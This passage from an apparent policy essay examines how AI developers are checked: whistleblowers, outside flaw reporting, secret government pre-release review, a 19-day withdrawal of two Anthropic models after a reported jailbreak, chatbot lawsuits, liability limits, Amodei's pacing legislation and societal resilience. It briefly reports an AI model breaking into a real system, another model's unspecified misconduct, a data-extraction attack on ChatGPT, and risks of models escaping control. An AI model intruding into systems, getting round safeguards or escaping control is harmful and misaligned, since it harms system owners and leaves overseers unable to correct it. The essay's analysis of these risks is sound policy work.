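Legal protection doesn't remove every reason for employees to stay silent. An employee with shares in the company loses money if her warning delays a profitable model. She also has to recognize a problem before she can report it. At Anthropic, evidence that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a real system went unrecognized for about seven months.

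Outside researchers have less access and often less protection. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it reproduce text from its training data, including people's contact details. The people whose details leaked had no way of knowing. The researchers told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing, as is customary for software flaws.

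*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes making it routine for outside researchers to report flaws in general-purpose AI. Researchers would file standardized reports that describe the flaw and how to reproduce it. Developers would run disclosure programs that cover more than conventional security bugs, and would promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. Testers need that promise because many companies' terms of use forbid the kinds of misuse they have to attempt, so a careful researcher can look like an attacker. The paper also proposes a central body to pass reports to every developer whose models might be affected, since a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often defeats another's.

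Such a program would work for the cases of the chatbot and the attacker's assistant, because outsiders can reproduce both on a released model. It would do nothing about a model that only employees can use. Developers would also have to separate good reports from bad ones, and credit bureaus' experience suggests that AI tools will make bad reports very easy to produce. Bommasani and colleagues recommended safe harbors for outside evaluators and protection for whistleblowers, but SB 53 provides only the whistleblower protection.

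### Government access before release

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the US government can examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But companies have since limited or withdrawn models at the government's insistence. OpenAI, for example, initially restricted the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system.

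Officials are well suited to test whether a model could help with a biological or cyber attack, because they have classified knowledge of real threats that a developer lacks. They are less likely to find harms that emerge over months of conversation. Because the framework is tied to release, a developer can also use a model internally for any length of time before the 30 days begin.

It is hard to judge how well the tests work because the administration hasn't published the framework. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details remained confidential. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to enforce its request for information, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). Conner lists basic questions that remain open, such as which models the framework covers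 and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters because an exercise by a British government institute exposed Mythos 5's misconduct, and a rule that kept foreign testers out would have removed that check.

Publishing the questions officials ask about biological weapons would help developers train models to pass and might also help attackers. But the government could keep those questions secret and still publish which models it reviews, how long a review takes, who decides and how to appeal.

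### The order that withdrew two models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the order as a directive to halt foreign use, but Anthropic shut down access to both models. They returned on July 1, after 19 days.

According to Masnick, a writer for the technology site Techdirt, the trigger was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and Amazon told the government about it. Fable 5 was open to everyone and was supposed to hand suspicious requests to a weaker model. If someone could reliably defeat that safeguard, officials had a reason to act before any victim appeared. Amazon was in effect what McCubbins and Schwartz call a fire alarm. It had expertise that ordinary users lack, and as one of Anthropic's largest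 investors it stood to lose from a false alarm, which makes its warning more credible, though it also develops competing models.

Anthropic made Mythos 5 available only to companies it had vetted. It had restricted earlier Mythos models to organizations that could use them to find and patch software weaknesses, so the withdrawal probably took a tool away from defenders as well as denying one to attackers. A narrower order might have suspended only Fable 5.

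The models' return doesn't show whether the order was a mistake. Anthropic may have fixed a serious flaw in those 19 days, or officials may have decided the flaw was less serious than they had thought. Without the evidence, other developers can't tell what to avoid, and the public can't tell whether the government acts too readily or not readily enough.

Mistaken stops would be common even with good reviewers. Suppose 5 of 100 new models are dangerous, and officials stop 4 of those but also 10 of the 95 safe ones, so 10 of their 14 stops are mistaken. If each mistaken stop costs $300 million, the total is $3 billion, and the policy pays for itself only if stopping a dangerous model prevents at least $750 million of harm on average. Stopping a model that could help cause a pandemic would easily prevent that much harm, but stopping one that helps with minor fraud would not.

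A quick appeal would reduce the harm from mistaken stops. The developer is the affected party here, and unlike most people who face an automated decision, it has lawyers, engineers and full access to the system. It lacks only the government's evidence. A developer told only that its model threatens national security can't show that the finding is wrong, just as the people in Stewart's cases couldn't when they received an explanation but no evidence.

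Unexplained stops can also make companies less forthcoming. A developer that expects officials to overreact to a reported flaw, rather than give the company a fair hearing, has a reason to delay reporting and to disclose as little as the law allows.

### Contestation now under way

Lawsuits over chatbots have gone further than most legal challenges to AI. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families.

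Companies changed their products while such cases were pending. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raine family sued, and Character.AI stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. The timing suggests that the lawsuits had an effect, though politicians and the press were also pressuring both companies. Settlements, however, end a case before a trial could make the company's internal evidence public and help testers learn what went wrong.

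Families in Europe will soon find it easier to sue. Strict EU product liability rules take effect on December 9, 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Under the directive, software counts as a product, medically recognized psychological injury counts as damage, and a claimant must prove that the product was defective but not that the company was careless. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence. The rules apply only to products that reach the market on or after that date.

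A government investigation can start without a victim. According to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the FTC has used its power over unfair and deceptive practices to subpoena both companies, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC can thus obtain records that no user knows exist, including internal company records. But deception requires a misleading claim, so a company that promises little about safety is less likely to be found deceptive. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and forbidding false statements about catastrophic risk.

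On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). They sued under California's laws against unfair business practices, and their evidence includes warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

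The nonprofits bringing this suit are trying to use a court as a check in advance, and the lack of a victim is one difficulty. A private plaintiff under California's unfair competition law must have lost money or property. The state's supreme court has held that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting resources to fight the practice, so the nonprofits may meet it too. They would still have to persuade a judge to decide how dangerous unreleased models are, with less technical help than a specialized agency would have. A chief executive's warning is an admission that a risk exists, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is or whether a court order would reduce it.

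### When the damage exceeds what a company can pay

According to Constantin, David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, prefers product liability to a system in which officials approve models. In a September interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said developers are responsible for safety and said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." Liability fits that view because it lets developers act without prior approval and makes them pay if they are wrong.

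Liability works well only for damage up to the value of the company, as Shavell's analysis implies. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion could take a precaution that would cut the damage from a possible attack from $2 trillion to $800 billion. Either amount would bankrupt the developer, so the precaution wouldn't reduce its losses, even though it would spare others $1.2 trillion. A court may also assign most of the blame to an attacker who can't pay or can't be found.

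Insurance can make liability work in more cases. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* reports that large insurers are piloting policies for losses from chatbots' false statements, where the victims are identifiable and the harm is easy to measure. An insurer that charges careless developers more gives them a reason to take care before anyone is hurt. For disasters on the scale of a nuclear accident, private insurers usually pay up to a ceiling, and the state may cover the rest. The paper asks whether the public should take on this risk for a private technology whose benefits are less clearly public than those of vaccines. Public cover could also make developers less careful unless they paid a premium that reflected the risk.

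Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that liability alone can't ensure safety and that regulation should supplement it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as adding that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued. This is close to Shavell's combination, but Amodei would hold companies liable only when they failed to exercise reasonable care. A victim would therefore have to prove carelessness, which the EU's new rules don't require. Mowshowitz, a critic of Anthropic who supports keeping liability, also thinks it isn't enough alone because the incentives are misaligned.

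### Amodei's proposal

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* so that efforts to prevent risks could keep up. On September 29, the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Two months later, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. On November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The table draws on that outline and on the summary by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter for investors.

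| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Developers assess every frontier model when training or internal use begins, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Agencies or licensed third parties test for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks, and the government can block a release or a training run |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access check that safety practices work as described |
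| Speed limit | A developer waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model helps build the next one |
| Pacing | An agency blocks models that cross a capability threshold without matching safeguards |

The plan mainly targets attackers' use of models and misbehavior inside the developer. Embedded evaluators, whom Parekh compares to the examiners that supervisors station in banks, could see a falsified experiment that would never produce a complaint. But they might come to identify with the staff they sit beside, as a regulator can with its industry. None of the five principles addresses a chatbot that harms one user over several months, unless the harm counts as a serious incident. Amodei would leave such cases largely to the courts and the states, which could pass stricter laws because a federal law would generally set a minimum.

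Amodei also wants a defined administrative process for blocking models, to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Anthropic has some reason to fear such decisions after June. Parekh points out that the power to block training, combined with the capability thresholds, would come close to requiring a license to train. A government could stop a model that had harmed nobody and posed no imminent danger. If a model might escape control during training, waiting for imminent danger would defeat the purpose of blocking it. But mistaken stops would be harder to detect if the government acted earlier, because nobody would learn how the blocked model would have behaved.

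Anthropic has adopted some of this voluntarily. It has begun working with embedded evaluators and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Its own speed limit, Parekh reports, is 14 days, far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law. Amodei argues for legislation because a company that waits alone falls behind its rivals. This also makes Anthropic's conduct so far weak evidence that it could tolerate the longer limit.

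Sacks calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a powerful company would shape the rules to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote him calling the requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and saying they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

How far the charge holds depends on which companies the law covers. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue. A federal law could do the same, which would spare a startup that adapts a model for dentists. But a challenger just over the threshold would still pay about as much as Anthropic to comply, with much less revenue. Safety advocates also worry that exempting small developers would leave out small models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. The charge applies less to the speed limit than to the audits, because making the leading company wait after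 each major advance gives its rivals time to catch up.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written before the second essay, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's November plan partly answers this objection by giving an agency the final decision. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh notes that their proposal specifies no role for government and no means of enforcement.

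Amodei's interest in the outcome is a reason to check the plan's details, such as who licenses the auditors and who sets the thresholds, but it doesn't show that the plan is wrong. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but any bill would still need President Trump's signature.

### Resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) would put less weight on controlling models. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they favor a broad set of defenses in which alignment is only one part. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected part and want to make it central.

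This argument for resilience is strongest for attacks. A hospital that has tested its backups and can run for two weeks without its network will suffer less from an intrusion, whether the attackers used Claude, a downloaded model or no AI at all, and nobody has to discover the model's role first. Resilience also limits the damage from whatever testers miss, so there are more disasters that a company or its insurer could pay for.

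Defenses such as backups help less against harms that are hard to recover from. Parents and crisis services can protect a vulnerable user only if they learn of the danger, and no backup can restore control over a model that has escaped it. Amodei disagrees with Kapoor and colleagues mainly about how much a few developers can control. If dangerous abilities spread within months to models that anyone can download, slowing the leading developers gives defenders some time, but defenses are still needed. If the worst risks come from the most advanced internal models, supervision inside a few companies could address much of the problem, while hospitals' backups could not.

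The defenses themselves may increasingly depend on AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that critical infrastructure in the United States is coming to depend on AI faster than its operators can guard against the risks. A hospital planning for an attack on its network would therefore also need a plan for running without its AI systems.
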